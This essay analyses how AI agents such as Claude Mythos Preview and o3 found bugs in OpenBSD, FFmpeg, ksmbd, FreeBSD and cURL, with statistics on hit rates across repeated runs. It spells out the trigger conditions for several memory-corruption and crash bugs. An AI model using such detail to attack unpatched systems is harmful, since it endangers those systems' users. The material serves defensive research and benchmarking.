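Plevinsky and Vainshtein (2019), in *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD*, reported a different flaw in the same function. An attacker could make the list of holes so long that searching it took too much processor time. Check Point Research, their employer's research group, printed the whole append step in its entry for that flaw, including the comment that `p` is "not NULL". The two researchers were following up on SACK problems in Linux and FreeBSD, so they may not have been looking for a crash of this kind.

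This type of mistake was also public. In November 2018 Matthew Dillon fixed a crash in DragonFly BSD, a related operating system, in which a number appeared to be both below the start of a SACK range and above its end. He traced it to the same overflow in signed subtraction, which also led to a NULL pointer. Dillon thought normal traffic couldn't cause the overflow, because TCP buffers don't grow to two gigabytes.

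Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can't have learned a previously unknown bug from its training data. That is true of the OpenBSD bug itself, but the model may have seen Dillon's explanation of nearly the same contradiction. It would still have had to recognize that the contradiction was possible in OpenBSD's separate code and connect it with the deletion of the only hole.

### What the repair restored

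OpenBSD (2026) fixed the bug by adding two lines and changing one, all in `tcp_sack_option`. The new lines reject a range that starts before the oldest unacknowledged byte. In the example, 150 − 10 becomes −116, so the function would ignore the range. The changed line checks that `p` is not NULL before the append step.

Either change would prevent the crash, but checking the range's start is the more complete fix. With only the NULL check, a range with a distant start could still reach the append step whenever another hole remained in the list. The function would then append a hole from 30 to 150, though OpenBSD had sent nothing beyond 39.

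The December 2000 copy of OpenBSD's *tcp_input.c* already made the same comparison of the start for packets that acknowledged no new data, and it would have rejected the range in the example. If a packet did acknowledge new data, the old code compared the start with the new acknowledgement instead, so a crash may still have been possible. With a new acknowledgement of 28, the start of 150 is 122 places ahead and passes the test, although a crash would also require the old hole to still be in the list.

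Anthropic describes the bug as 27 years old, counting from the year OpenBSD added SACK. The faulty append step and the comparison method may well be that old, but at least one version in between had a test that blocked the simplest route to the crash. The change log for *tcp_input.c* lists several revisions to the SACK code in 2017 and a limit of 128 holes in 2019, added in response to Plevinsky and Vainshtein. Its entries from 2016 to 2021 contain no mention of removing the test.

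Plura notes in *OpenBSD 7.9* that OpenBSD released the repair on 25 March 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, and labelled it a reliability fix. Plura doubts that the crash ever happened in practice. This doubt is probably justified, since ordinary software has no reason to send a range that starts two billion bytes away from the data.

### A slice with the number 65,535

H.264 is a widely used video compression format. It divides each frame into macroblocks, squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and groups runs of macroblocks into one or more slices. While decoding a macroblock, FFmpeg sometimes needs pixels from the one next to it, but it may use them only if both macroblocks belong to the same slice.

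FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every position in the frame. The table also has some padding, so that a macroblock at the edge of the picture can look up a neighbour that does not exist. Each entry is a 16-bit number. Before decoding begins, FFmpeg fills the table with −1, which in an unsigned 16-bit entry becomes 65,535. This is a sentinel value meaning that no slice owns the position, much as SQLite uses −1 for a row ID. In shortened form:

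```c
memset(table, -1, size);           // every entry becomes 65,535

/* ... later, for each macroblock ... */
table[here] = slice_num;           // record which slice this is
if (table[left] == slice_num)      // is the left neighbour in it too?
    use_neighbour(left);
```

The slice counter, `slice_num`, is a 32-bit number, and FFmpeg sets no limit on it. It stays small in real videos, which use a handful of slices per frame. In a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last is slice 65,535. If a macroblock of that slice is at the left edge of the picture, the padding beside it is also marked 65,535, so FFmpeg treats a nonexistent neighbour as part of the slice and writes outside the memory it allocated.

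| Slice number | Number stored in the table | Equal to the sentinel 65,535? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | No |
| 65,534 | 65,534 | No |
| 65,535 | 65,535 | Yes |
| 65,536 | 0, because only 16 bits fit | No |

In the last row, slice 65,536 does not match the sentinel, or even the 0 that it stored for itself, because FFmpeg uses the full 32-bit counter in the comparison. Losing the upper bits is a mistake, but it doesn't cause the collision. Small entries allow the collision because they keep the sentinel low enough for the slice counter to reach. With 32-bit entries, −1 would become about 4.3 billion as an unsigned number, which is more slices than any frame could contain.

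In the second SQLite bug, a 16-bit field turned a valid position into a negative one. In FFmpeg, by contrast, slice number 65,535 fits in its 16-bit entry but has the wrong meaning there.

### Which FFmpeg functions the bug connects

Carlini and colleagues explain the FFmpeg bug without naming any functions, but tosanjay names two in a later analysis. `ff_h264_alloc_tables` creates the table and fills it with the sentinel. `ff_h264_decode_mb_cabac`, which decodes a macroblock, stores the slice number and compares it with a neighbour's entry. Tosanjay found no upper limit on the counter before the store, and suggests that a function for slice headers increases the counter, but lists this as still to check.

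These names come from a compiled copy of FFmpeg. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much of the interpretation, and the analysis describes the bug as plausible but unverified. Carlini and colleagues describe the neighbour test as part of the deblocking filter, which smooths the edges between macroblocks, whereas tosanjay's comparison is in the decoding step before it. Several functions probably use the table in the same way.

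Explaining the bug therefore requires three facts: the setup code fills the table, including its padding, with 65,535; the counter can reach that number; and the neighbour test does not distinguish an empty position from a real slice. These facts involve two functions that can be named and probably a third that increases the counter.

The age of this bug also depends on what counts as its start. FFmpeg's developers have used −1 as the marker since they introduced the H.264 decoder in 2003. Carlini and colleagues write that this became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers refactored the code (reorganized it without intending to change what it did). They don't describe what the refactoring changed. The nfsd overflow also became possible only through a later change.

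According to Anthropic's announcement, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reports it, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without finding the problem. Tests could easily miss it because the line gives the right answer for every slice number below 65,535, and running it again with small numbers tests nothing new. If every slice contains a different macroblock, a frame needs at least 65,536 macroblocks to reach the collision, which is the number in a frame of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. Every slice also runs the same code, so a fuzzer has the same difficulty that AFL had with SQLite's row ID.

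### Whether "cross-function" is the right description

The FFmpeg bug fits the definition of cross-function reasoning because neither function looks wrong on its own. The decoding function makes a reasonable comparison between two slice numbers, and the setup function marks a table as empty in a common way. The OpenBSD bug fits the definition poorly because all the relevant code is in one function and a few short macros.

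But the number of functions involved does not explain why people missed either bug for so long. The Kerberos bug spans three functions, yet Heelan could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes because each step follows from the one before. In the OpenBSD bug, the difficult step is to question the seemingly simple logic that a number can't be both below 10 and above 30. A reader who accepts that logic has no reason to look for a way to reach the append step with an empty list. The comment that `p` is not NULL further discourages the search.

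FFmpeg assumes that no frame has more than a few thousand slices. No single function depends on this by itself, and the code doesn't state it anywhere. A reader could have all three functions on one screen and still miss the bug by thinking only of normal video.

In both programs, the hard part is noticing an unstated limit on a number and then working out who controls that number. A long context helps a model find the relevant lines, but does little to make it check the assumptions behind them. This makes the OpenBSD bug an awkward case for tests like Fort's, which give a model the vulnerable function. That function contains nearly everything the model needs, so the test removes the search for relevant code but still requires most of the reasoning.

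The number of functions still affects how much of the relevant code a model sees at once. An agent that starts with `tcp_input.c` has two of the three OpenBSD facts in its first file. For the FFmpeg bug, an agent has to connect code that runs once during setup with code that runs for every macroblock. The tool behind tosanjay's analysis missed that connection on its first attempt, even though the bug was already public, and succeeded only after its developer refined its rules.

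### How Anthropic's agents searched and tested

Anthropic used the same scaffold for both bugs. Like Carlini's earlier script for the Linux kernel, it starts one agent per file, but it adds a ranking step before the search and a check after it.

In the ranking step, Claude rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. By this standard, `tcp_input.c` should rank near the top and `tcp_seq.h`, which mostly defines macros, near the bottom. The agents begin with the highest-rated files, so a low rating delays the agent assigned to that file, but an agent working on another file can still open it.

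Each agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with the program, its source code and no internet access, so it couldn't look up Dillon's repair or any other report during the search, although it might remember them from training. The prompt is about a paragraph long and amounts to a request to find a security vulnerability in the program. Unlike Heelan's prompt for o3, it doesn't name a type of bug, at least in Carlini and colleagues' summary.

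In a typical attempt, the agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis, and runs the program to test it. It can add code that prints a variable's value, or pause the program with a debugger. For FFmpeg, it also had AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. An agent with these tools could check whether the slice counter reached 65,535 and whether the table entry beside it had the same value. It finishes by reporting either no bug or a bug with a test that demonstrates it.

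Anthropic then gives each report to a fresh Mythos Preview agent and asks whether the bug is "real and interesting", mainly to remove bugs that are valid but hardly matter. This agent already has the report's explanation, so it has to recognize a bug rather than find one.

AddressSanitizer makes the results for FFmpeg quite reliable, and Carlini and colleagues had seen no false positives there when they wrote. But a sanitizer confirms only that an invalid access occurred, so a model can still explain the cause wrongly, as Ding and Wu's review of CyberGym showed.

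It is less clear how an agent would have tested the OpenBSD bug. A container normally uses its host's kernel, so running OpenBSD's kernel would have required a virtual machine. The agent could instead have copied `tcp_sack_option` into a small test program. Carlini and colleagues don't mention either approach.

### What is missing from the account

Anthropic has not published a transcript for either bug, so outsiders can't tell which file the successful agent started from, what else it opened, or how many hypotheses it rejected. The OpenBSD bug came from one of about a thousand runs, and there is no count of how many others reported it. Carlini and colleagues write that the model found the missing check on the start of the range and "then found a second bug" in the append step. This suggests an order of discovery, but they may have chosen that order because it is easy to explain.

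Judging by what it takes to trigger them, the OpenBSD and FFmpeg bugs are probably better evidence of reasoning from the code than the SQLite bug is, even though Google published part of a transcript and Anthropic published none. Big Sleep could have reached SQLite's −1 by a lucky choice of query, because conditions on the row ID are common. A lucky crash is much less likely in the other two. In OpenBSD, the start of the range has to fall in a narrow band about two billion bytes from the data, and in FFmpeg a single frame needs more than 65,000 slices. An agent that had not yet noticed the limits of the comparison or of the table would have had little reason to try either. It might still have tried extreme values such as 2³¹ routinely and found a crash before it had an explanation, though this is more likely for OpenBSD than for FFmpeg.

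Two of Anthropic's later records for FFmpeg credit Claude Mythos Preview with discovering a bug, but they differ in how much they explain. *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6* describes a read one byte before the start of a buffer. It identifies the line that makes the read and the function that reserved the memory, and reports that the crash was identical in all three test runs. *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7* describes a crash found by fuzzing an audio decoder and gives neither the faulty line nor the cause.

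## How often repeated runs miss the same bug

Heelan's ksmbd experiment is unusually useful, although its models date from early 2025 or before, because he counted the runs that failed, while announcements of discoveries describe the run that worked. He gave o3 and two Claude models the same code 100 times each and recorded how often they reported the Kerberos bug, in which ksmbd releases a user object during a repeated login and then uses it again.

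### 100 runs at two sizes

Heelan wanted to estimate how o3 would perform inside an automatic bug-finding system. Such a system needs a rule for choosing code, so for the smaller input he followed calls from the session setup handler to a depth of three, then added the code that reads a request, chooses its handler and closes the connection. He reasoned that without this extra code, the model would have to guess what the data structures contained and would report more false positives. The input was 3,300 lines, or about 27,000 tokens.

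His second input contained all the command handlers, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. If o3 could still find bugs in that much code, a tool could give o3 whole files instead of preparing a separate input for each handler.

| Model | Code in view | Runs that found the Kerberos bug | Plausible hit rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 | 3.5–15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 | 0.6–8.5% |
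| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 | 0–3.6% |
| o3 | 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 | 0.03–5.4% |

For o3 on the smaller input, Heelan reports 8 hits, 66 runs that found no bug, and 28 false positives. These add up to 102, but there were only 100 runs. He calls the 28 "reports", so a couple of runs may have produced more than one, or one of the numbers may be wrong. The discrepancy is too small to change any conclusion here.

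In 66 of the 100 runs, o3 reported that this code contained no bug. A single run would therefore most likely have missed the bug, and a majority vote among all 100 runs would have given the same wrong answer.

Heelan doesn't say how many runs found the logoff bug, which o3 found in the larger input. He writes only that he came across a report of it in the output from the other runs. Simon Willison wrote in a summary of Heelan's post that o3 found the logoff bug in 1 of 100 runs, but Heelan gives that figure for the Kerberos bug.

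Willison could still be right, because Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1:50 "in this case", which would fit one report of each bug among 100 answers. However, Heelan doesn't say what he counted as noise. If it includes answers of "no bug", which take seconds to read, the ratio is less discouraging than it sounds.

Even an exact count for the logoff bug would probably overstate o3's hit rate. Heelan learned of the bug only because a run reported it, so the lowest hit rate he could have observed was 1 in 100. A bug with a true hit rate of 0.3% has about a 26% chance of turning up in 100 runs, and if it does, its observed rate will be at least 1%. The same bias affects every newly discovered bug, because nobody can count the misses for a bug that is still unknown.

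### What the counts can settle

The intervals in the table show which hit rates fit each result. If o3's true hit rate on the smaller input were below 3.5%, it would get eight or more hits in 100 runs less than one time in forty. If the rate were above 15%, eight or fewer hits would be just as unlikely.

Heelan calls the fall from 8 hits to 1 "a clear drop in performance". If the size of the input made no difference, the nine hits would have been equally likely to come from either set of runs, and a split as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 3.5% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). The drop is therefore probably real, but the true rate could have fallen by a factor of two or by a factor of fifty.

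It is also unclear whether the length of the input caused the drop. The larger input contained at least one more real bug and many more places that might look suspicious, so the model could have reported something else and stopped there. Results from other software offer some evidence that length matters. Among the 95 vulnerabilities in HoF-Bench, Simecek and colleagues found that models did worse on tasks with more source code (correlation −0.47 overall and −0.53 for C programs), though larger programs also differ from smaller ones in other ways.

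If o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were equally good at finding the bug, a gap at least as wide as 8 hits to 3 would still appear about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence for the two- to threefold improvement Heelan infers from it. He would have needed roughly 320 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a hit rate of 8% from one of 3%. The evidence that o3 outperforms Sonnet 3.5 is much stronger, since equally good models would produce a split as uneven as 8 to 0 less than 1% of the time.

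### How many runs are enough

For independent runs the chances of a miss multiply, which is why the chance of at least one hit in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the hit rate. Setting this equal to a desired chance *c* and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*)

For o3 on the smaller input, a 95% chance of at least one hit requires log(0.05) / log(0.92) = 35.9, or 36 runs.

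| Hit rate | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9 | 36 |
| 3% | 23 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |

These numbers are uncertain because the hit rates are uncertain. The hit rate could be anywhere between 3.5% and 15%, so the 36 runs could be anywhere from 85 to 19. For the larger input, the range is 54 to about 10,000 runs, which is so wide that it is hardly useful for planning.

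The larger input has a lower hit rate and also uses more tokens per run. Thirty-six runs on the smaller input use about 1 million tokens of code, while 299 runs on the larger one use about 30 million. This comparison favors the smaller input because Heelan already knew which handler contained the Kerberos bug. Someone who didn't know would have to build an input for every handler. If there were twenty such inputs, for example, 36 runs on each would use about 19 million tokens, and the advantage of small inputs would mostly disappear.

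Small inputs can also make a bug impossible to confirm. An input built by following calls from one handler would leave out some of the facts needed to confirm the logoff bug, and those facts would still be missing after 300 runs.

### Runs that fail together

The formula assumes that runs are independent and that *p* stays the same. Heelan's experiment comes close to this, because every run used the same prompt and model, and nothing passed from one run to the next. Someone who repeats the experiment may get a different *p*, since Heelan had to regenerate the file of code before publishing it. He believes the new file is effectively identical but had not rerun the experiment.

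The assumption fails when people put an average hit rate into the formula. Suppose a model finds each of five bugs in half of its runs and never finds another five. Its average hit rate is 25%, so the formula gives a 94% chance of finding a given bug within ten runs. In fact, ten runs would almost certainly find the first five, or half of the bugs, and more runs would not find the rest.

Real results partly follow this pattern. In HoF-Bench, a single pass found on average 68% of the vulnerabilities a model found over four passes. If all of those had the same hit rate, about 21% should have turned up in all four passes (calculated from the benchmark's published averages), but 38% did. The vulnerabilities therefore differ in how hard they are for a model to find, with some turning up nearly every time and others only occasionally.

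Simecek and colleagues tested this more formally with two kinds of statistical model, both of which give each scanner a strength and each vulnerability a difficulty. One kind treats repeated passes as independent, with a chance of success that depends only on those two numbers. The other allows the results of repeated passes to cluster, and it fitted the data far better. They conclude that repeated passes are correlated. One pass may have influenced another, but the clustering could also appear if some language models were good at particular vulnerabilities, whatever their general strength. In either case, a scanner's average score doesn't indicate how many runs it will take to find a particular bug.

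Ten models made four passes each with a generated briefing on the code, and 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities went undetected in all forty passes. Nine of those 11 are in C programs. Simecek and colleagues suggest, as a guess, that bugs in C more often depend on information built up across many calls, so the evidence lies outside the files the model sees. If so, running the model again with the same files would not help much.

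Runs can also miss the same bug because they share an earlier step. In the Pillow experiment in *The History Is the Detector*, all ten scans started from the same 30,594 places in the code, and a language model then judged which were buggy. Every scan would miss a bug outside those places. The paper concludes that repetition can correct mistakes in the model's judgement but can't add candidates that the earlier step left out.

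Repeating the scan still helped within those limits. The second scan added 32 new findings on average and the third added 18. Any three scans found about 76% of what all ten found, and any five found about 86%. Of one group of five vulnerabilities, a typical scan reported one, while the ten scans together reported four.

The share of combined findings that an average run contains depends heavily on the number of runs. With two runs it must be at least half, because every finding came from at least one of them. The minimum is a quarter with four runs and a tenth with ten. The 68–91% that Galea Curmi and Wilde measured over two runs is therefore less impressive than it looks. Depending on the model, the two runs had between 35% and 83% of their combined findings in common.

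Switching models can find more bugs than rerunning the same one. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, which ran 24 combinations of model and scaffold twice each, the best pair of runs found only 60.4% of the 265 confirmed security flaws, and 14.3% of the flaws were found by only one model. In HoF-Bench, twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while four passes of the strongest single model found 65 for $128. Different models miss partly different bugs, so a second model can find a bug that the first would almost never find.

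### The reports that somebody has to check

Extra runs also bring more false reports. At the rates Heelan observed on the smaller input, 36 runs of o3 would produce about three reports of the Kerberos bug, ten false positives and 24 answers of "no bug". Someone would have to read about 13 reports to find the three correct ones. That is manageable for one handler, but it would be a large job across a whole kernel.

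Of the 161 distinct reports in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* that matched no known flaw, half appeared in only one of five identical runs, and 14% appeared in all five. Most of the known flaws that models found appeared in every run, so a fifth run on that benchmark would mainly add new reports to check.

Keeping only the findings that several runs agree on would work well for the easy flaws in Snyk's small programs, but it would discard the kind of bug Heelan was looking for, because 92 of o3's 100 runs failed to report it. Even models that usually do well can give different results from one run to the next. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran each model three times on the same web plugins, and no model gave consistent results. The paper compares some models' consistency to a coin flip and recommends several runs.

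Automatic checking reduces the problem. Heelan writes that if a tool can verify a model's answers, it doesn't matter whether 99% of them are nonsense. In a comment that InfoQ (2026) quotes, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, says that a second model often tries to reproduce each bug, and the false reports that fail this test never reach a person.

Filtering out reports that a checker can't reproduce lowers the number of false positives, but it works best for bugs that crash reliably. A race such as the one at logoff may need exact timing, so the checker could reject a correct report, and the run would count as a miss.

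A model with a low false-positive rate can still miss most bugs. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, about 70–90% of what most models reported was correct, yet several of them found only 13–17% of the flaws. Developers who see only the reports could easily overestimate such a model, because the reports are usually right.

### Running small models many times

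If a cheap model has a low hit rate, running it repeatedly may still cost less than running an expensive one once. Hacktron, which sells automated code scanning, tested this on oauth2-proxy, a program that checks whether visitors to a website have logged in. One of its researchers had already spent one to two days and about $200 on a guided search with Claude Code. Hacktron then ran eight models on the same code, six to ten times each, to see whether they found two flaws that each let a visitor get past the login check.

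| Model | Runs that found flaw A | Runs that found flaw B | Findings per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 260 | $79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1,120 | $122 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 180 | $7.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 30 | $12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 490 | $10 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 78 | $2.80 |
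| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 390 | $55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 264 | $3.70 |

Hacktron treats the last row as an outlier, partly because it had developed its prompts with that model, and bases its argument on the other small models. GPT-5.4 nano found flaw A in one run out of ten, so by the formula, 20 runs should have an almost 90% chance of finding it at least once, at a total cost of about $56.

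That calculation rests on one hit in ten runs, which is consistent with any hit rate from about 0.3% to 45%. At the low end, 20 runs would have only about a 5% chance of finding the flaw. Claude Haiku 4.5 never found flaw A, and the data don't show whether it needs more runs or can't find the flaw at all.

If its observed rates hold, three runs of GPT-5.4 mini would find each flaw more than 90% of the time, for about $30. Claude Opus 4.6 would need two runs to do the same, for about $158.

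But Hacktron stopped the test before checking whether the findings were real. Three runs of GPT-5.4 mini produce about 1,470 findings and two runs of Opus produce about 520, before removing duplicates between runs. Using the small model saves $128 but adds about 950 findings to check, so the saving disappears if each check costs more than about 13 cents. A model might be able to check a finding for that price, but a person couldn't. Hacktron also says that large models check findings more accurately, which weakens the case for using small models alone.

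The experiment also shows how *p* can vary between runs that look identical. Flaw A is harmless when oauth2-proxy works alone. It matters only when another web server relies on oauth2-proxy to decide whether to admit a visitor and treats its response to a health check as approval. Hacktron compared the prompt from a successful case with one from a failure, and only the successful prompt described this arrangement. Without that description, a model had good reason to conclude that the code was safe. The hit rate in the table is therefore an average over good and bad prompts, and repeating a bad prompt would probably help little.

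Hacktron accepts that browsers and kernels may need stronger models. Its results are evidence that repeated runs can make up for a weaker model on some flaws, but they provide little evidence about bugs like those in ksmbd.

### Campaigns over many files

The best-known searches of 2026 used far more runs than Heelan's but spread them across large codebases. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000, or less than $20 a run on average. The search produced several dozen findings besides the TCP bug. If there were about fifty, each cost around $400, not counting the human work of checking it. On FFmpeg, several hundred runs cost about $10,000.

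The run that found the TCP bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that figure makes sense only "with full hindsight". Nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the bug, so the cost of finding it is closer to the cost of the whole search divided among everything the search found.

The hit rate for the TCP bug is unclear from one find in 1,000 runs, because most of the agents started from files unrelated to TCP. The rate would be one in three if only three runs opened the relevant code, but much lower if the bug is visible from many files and most agents overlooked it. Anthropic could narrow this down by rerunning the successful agent a hundred times from the same starting file, but it has published no such test.

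Assigning a different file to each agent is sensible if the aim is to find as many bugs as possible, but it still misses many. Suppose an agent finds a typical bug 8% of the time when assigned the bug's own file, and almost never when assigned any other. One pass over every file would then find about one such bug in twelve, so a long list of discoveries would suggest that many similar bugs remain rather than that the search was thorough.

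Totals from other organisations also don't show how many bugs the model missed. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, and Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. The false-positive rate doesn't measure missed bugs either.

### One scan of cURL

A scan that finds very little is just as hard to interpret. cURL is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but someone else ended up running the scan and sent him a report in May 2026.

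*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of cURL code. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The cURL team agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. Three others were false positives that described documented behaviour, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false reports. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing and saw no evidence of a big advance over earlier AI tools.

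In the preceding eight to ten months, three of those earlier tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. They would have removed the easy bugs first. The remaining bugs had, on average, low hit rates, so, as Stenberg himself notes, any model would have found fewer in May than a year earlier.

The scan had not exhausted the supply, either. Cumulative counts make this clear:

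- By 12 June, cURL had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for publication, according to Stenberg's weekly email of that date. A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, had just spent a week on the code and reported 22 issues, one of which the team had confirmed as a vulnerability.
- The next release, later that month, published all 18, which Stenberg's email of 26 June calls a record for a single release.
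- In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service reported another 45. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five, all low in severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. By then it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

If all 18 vulnerabilities in the June release had been in the code that Mythos scanned, the scan would have found one in 18. The real proportion is uncertain because developers may have fixed some of them before the scan or introduced others after it. Different people and tools also found them, and the team was becoming stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability. Even so, the scan seems very likely to have missed several real flaws.

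One disappointing scan doesn't settle whether Mythos is better than other models, and it is poor evidence that the model lacks ability. The scan was a single attempt under unknown conditions. Its report describes several copies of the model reading files in parallel and a main session checking each candidate, but Stenberg wrote in July that he couldn't share the prompts or details of the process because he hadn't run the scan. A second scan with the same model might have found a different set of flaws, as happened with Pillow.

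### Older and newer models

Comparisons of older and newer models also lack counts. Carlini repeated his search of the Linux kernel with earlier versions of Claude. Lynch reports in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, then eight and six months old, found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found. Lynch does not give the fraction or the number of runs.

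The number of runs could change the result a great deal. If a new model finds each bug in a group in 30% of runs and an old one finds each in 5%, the new model will find about six times as many after one run each. After ten runs, it will have found about 97% of them and the old model about 40%, which is a lead of less than two and a half times. A "small fraction" in a search with one run per file may therefore mean that the older models found the bugs less reliably, rather than that they couldn't find them.

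In a related test, Carlini and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run. Sonnet and Opus each reached the mildest grade 150 to 175 times and the next grade about 100 times. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in those two grades. If the grades don't overlap, the crash rate per run was a little under 4% for Sonnet and Opus and 8.5% for Mythos Preview.

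This is stronger evidence of progress than Lynch's account because each model had the same number of attempts. But it counts crashes, and several starting points may lead to the same bug. It also doesn't show whether a model that failed from one starting point would have succeeded on a second try.

Heelan's test would make a good benchmark, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of it with a 2026 model. In the comments under his post, he said he planned to include Gemini 2.5 Pro and the latest Claude models in new experiments. He also promised a later post on how o3 performed across all the ksmbd bugs he had found.

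*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large test and includes 137 past vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, solved 58% of the benchmark's 344 tasks across the kernel and two browser engines. Each task includes instructions for triggering a particular bug, so the score measures how well agents reproduce known bugs and can't be compared with o3's rate of 8 in 100.

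A repeat of the ksmbd test would now be hard to interpret because newer models may have learned about both bugs from Heelan's post. A fair repeat would need a similarly difficult bug that nobody has written about.

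## Whether other models find the same bugs with more or less context

Heelan tested models on a bug he had found himself. Since April 2026, other researchers have run similar tests on bugs that Anthropic credited to Claude Mythos Preview, a model initially available only to selected organisations. Most used the OpenBSD crash, caused by a faulty comparison of TCP sequence numbers, and a simpler overflow in FreeBSD. The researchers disagree about whether finding such bugs depends mainly on the model or on the scaffold that controls what the model reads.

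### The FreeBSD bug: one function and one limit

FreeBSD is an open-source operating system common in servers and storage devices. Its NFS server can use a system called RPCSEC_GSS to check who sent a request. As part of this check, `svc_rpc_gss_validate` rebuilds the request's header in a buffer on the stack and adds the credential, the data with which the client identifies itself. In shortened form:

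```c
int32_t rpchdr[128 / sizeof(int32_t)];   // room for 128 bytes

/* ... write eight header fields of four bytes each ... */

if (oa->oa_length)                       // is there a credential?
    memcpy(buf, oa->oa_base, oa->oa_length);   // copy all of it
```

The eight fields take up 32 bytes of the buffer, which leaves 96 for the credential. The client sets the credential's length, and the function checks only that it isn't zero. According to Johnston (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, the length can reach 400 bytes, so the copy can write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer. Johnston's fix, which FreeBSD published in March 2026 for CVE-2026-4747, rejects any credential longer than 96 bytes.

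The only fact needed from outside the function is the 400-byte limit. If the limit were 96 bytes, the missing check would be harmless, so a complete explanation has to include the limit. A reviewer who saw only this function would still have good reason to report the copy. The bug therefore requires much less cross-function reasoning than the nfsd overflow, where one client's lock determines the length of another client's reply.

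### Eight models and one function

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, Fort sent the FreeBSD function to eight cheap models, each in a single request without tools. All eight reported the overflow, including the smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token. Fort concluded that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that a company's lasting advantage comes from the scaffold and the expertise built into it.

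Seven of the models calculated that 96 bytes were left in the buffer. DeepSeek R1 calculated 88 because it counted 40 bytes as already used. Fort called this answer arguably the most precise because it includes the credential's type and length in the header. But those two fields are already among the eight header fields, and Johnston's check allows 96 bytes.

The prompt helped the models a great deal. A commenter replying to johnfn on the forum Hacker News quoted its opening, which identifies the network packet as the source of the credential's length and gives the maximum as 400 bytes. This was the one fact the models needed from outside the function. By the commenter's count, the prompt also included only 27 of the function's roughly 60 lines.

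For the OpenBSD bug, Fort gave the models the hint to "consider wraparound behavior", and wraparound is the step that makes the crash possible. Only GPT-OSS-120b gave the whole explanation, though Kimi K2 gave most of it. DeepSeek R1 considered wraparound and dismissed it, and Qwen3 32B called the code "robust to such scenarios". These failures are more informative than the one success because the hint had already pointed the models to wraparound.

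Another commenter, tptacek, objected that the small models had not found the FreeBSD bug but had merely "distinguished it, when presented with it". A third, apgwoz, argued that isolating the function is acceptable if a scaffold could have gathered the same context by itself. The FreeBSD prompt mostly meets this reasonable standard, since a program could look up the 400-byte limit. The wraparound hint is harder to justify, because a general checklist of common mistakes might include wraparound but would include many other things too.

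### The same function after the repair

A model that reports a bug in every function would also have scored perfectly on Fort's FreeBSD test. Chase Brower noticed that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired version. Fort then gave seven of the models both versions, usually three times each.

| Model | Found the bug in the vulnerable version | Called the repaired version safe | OpenBSD explanation, one run |
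|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Complete |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | None, called the code safe |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | None |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Mostly complete |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | NULL pointer only |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | None |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | NULL pointer only |

The models found the bug in all 20 runs on the vulnerable version, but called the repaired version safe in only 6 of 19 runs. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b reported a vulnerability in every run on both versions, so their success on the vulnerable version is not evidence that they noticed the missing check.

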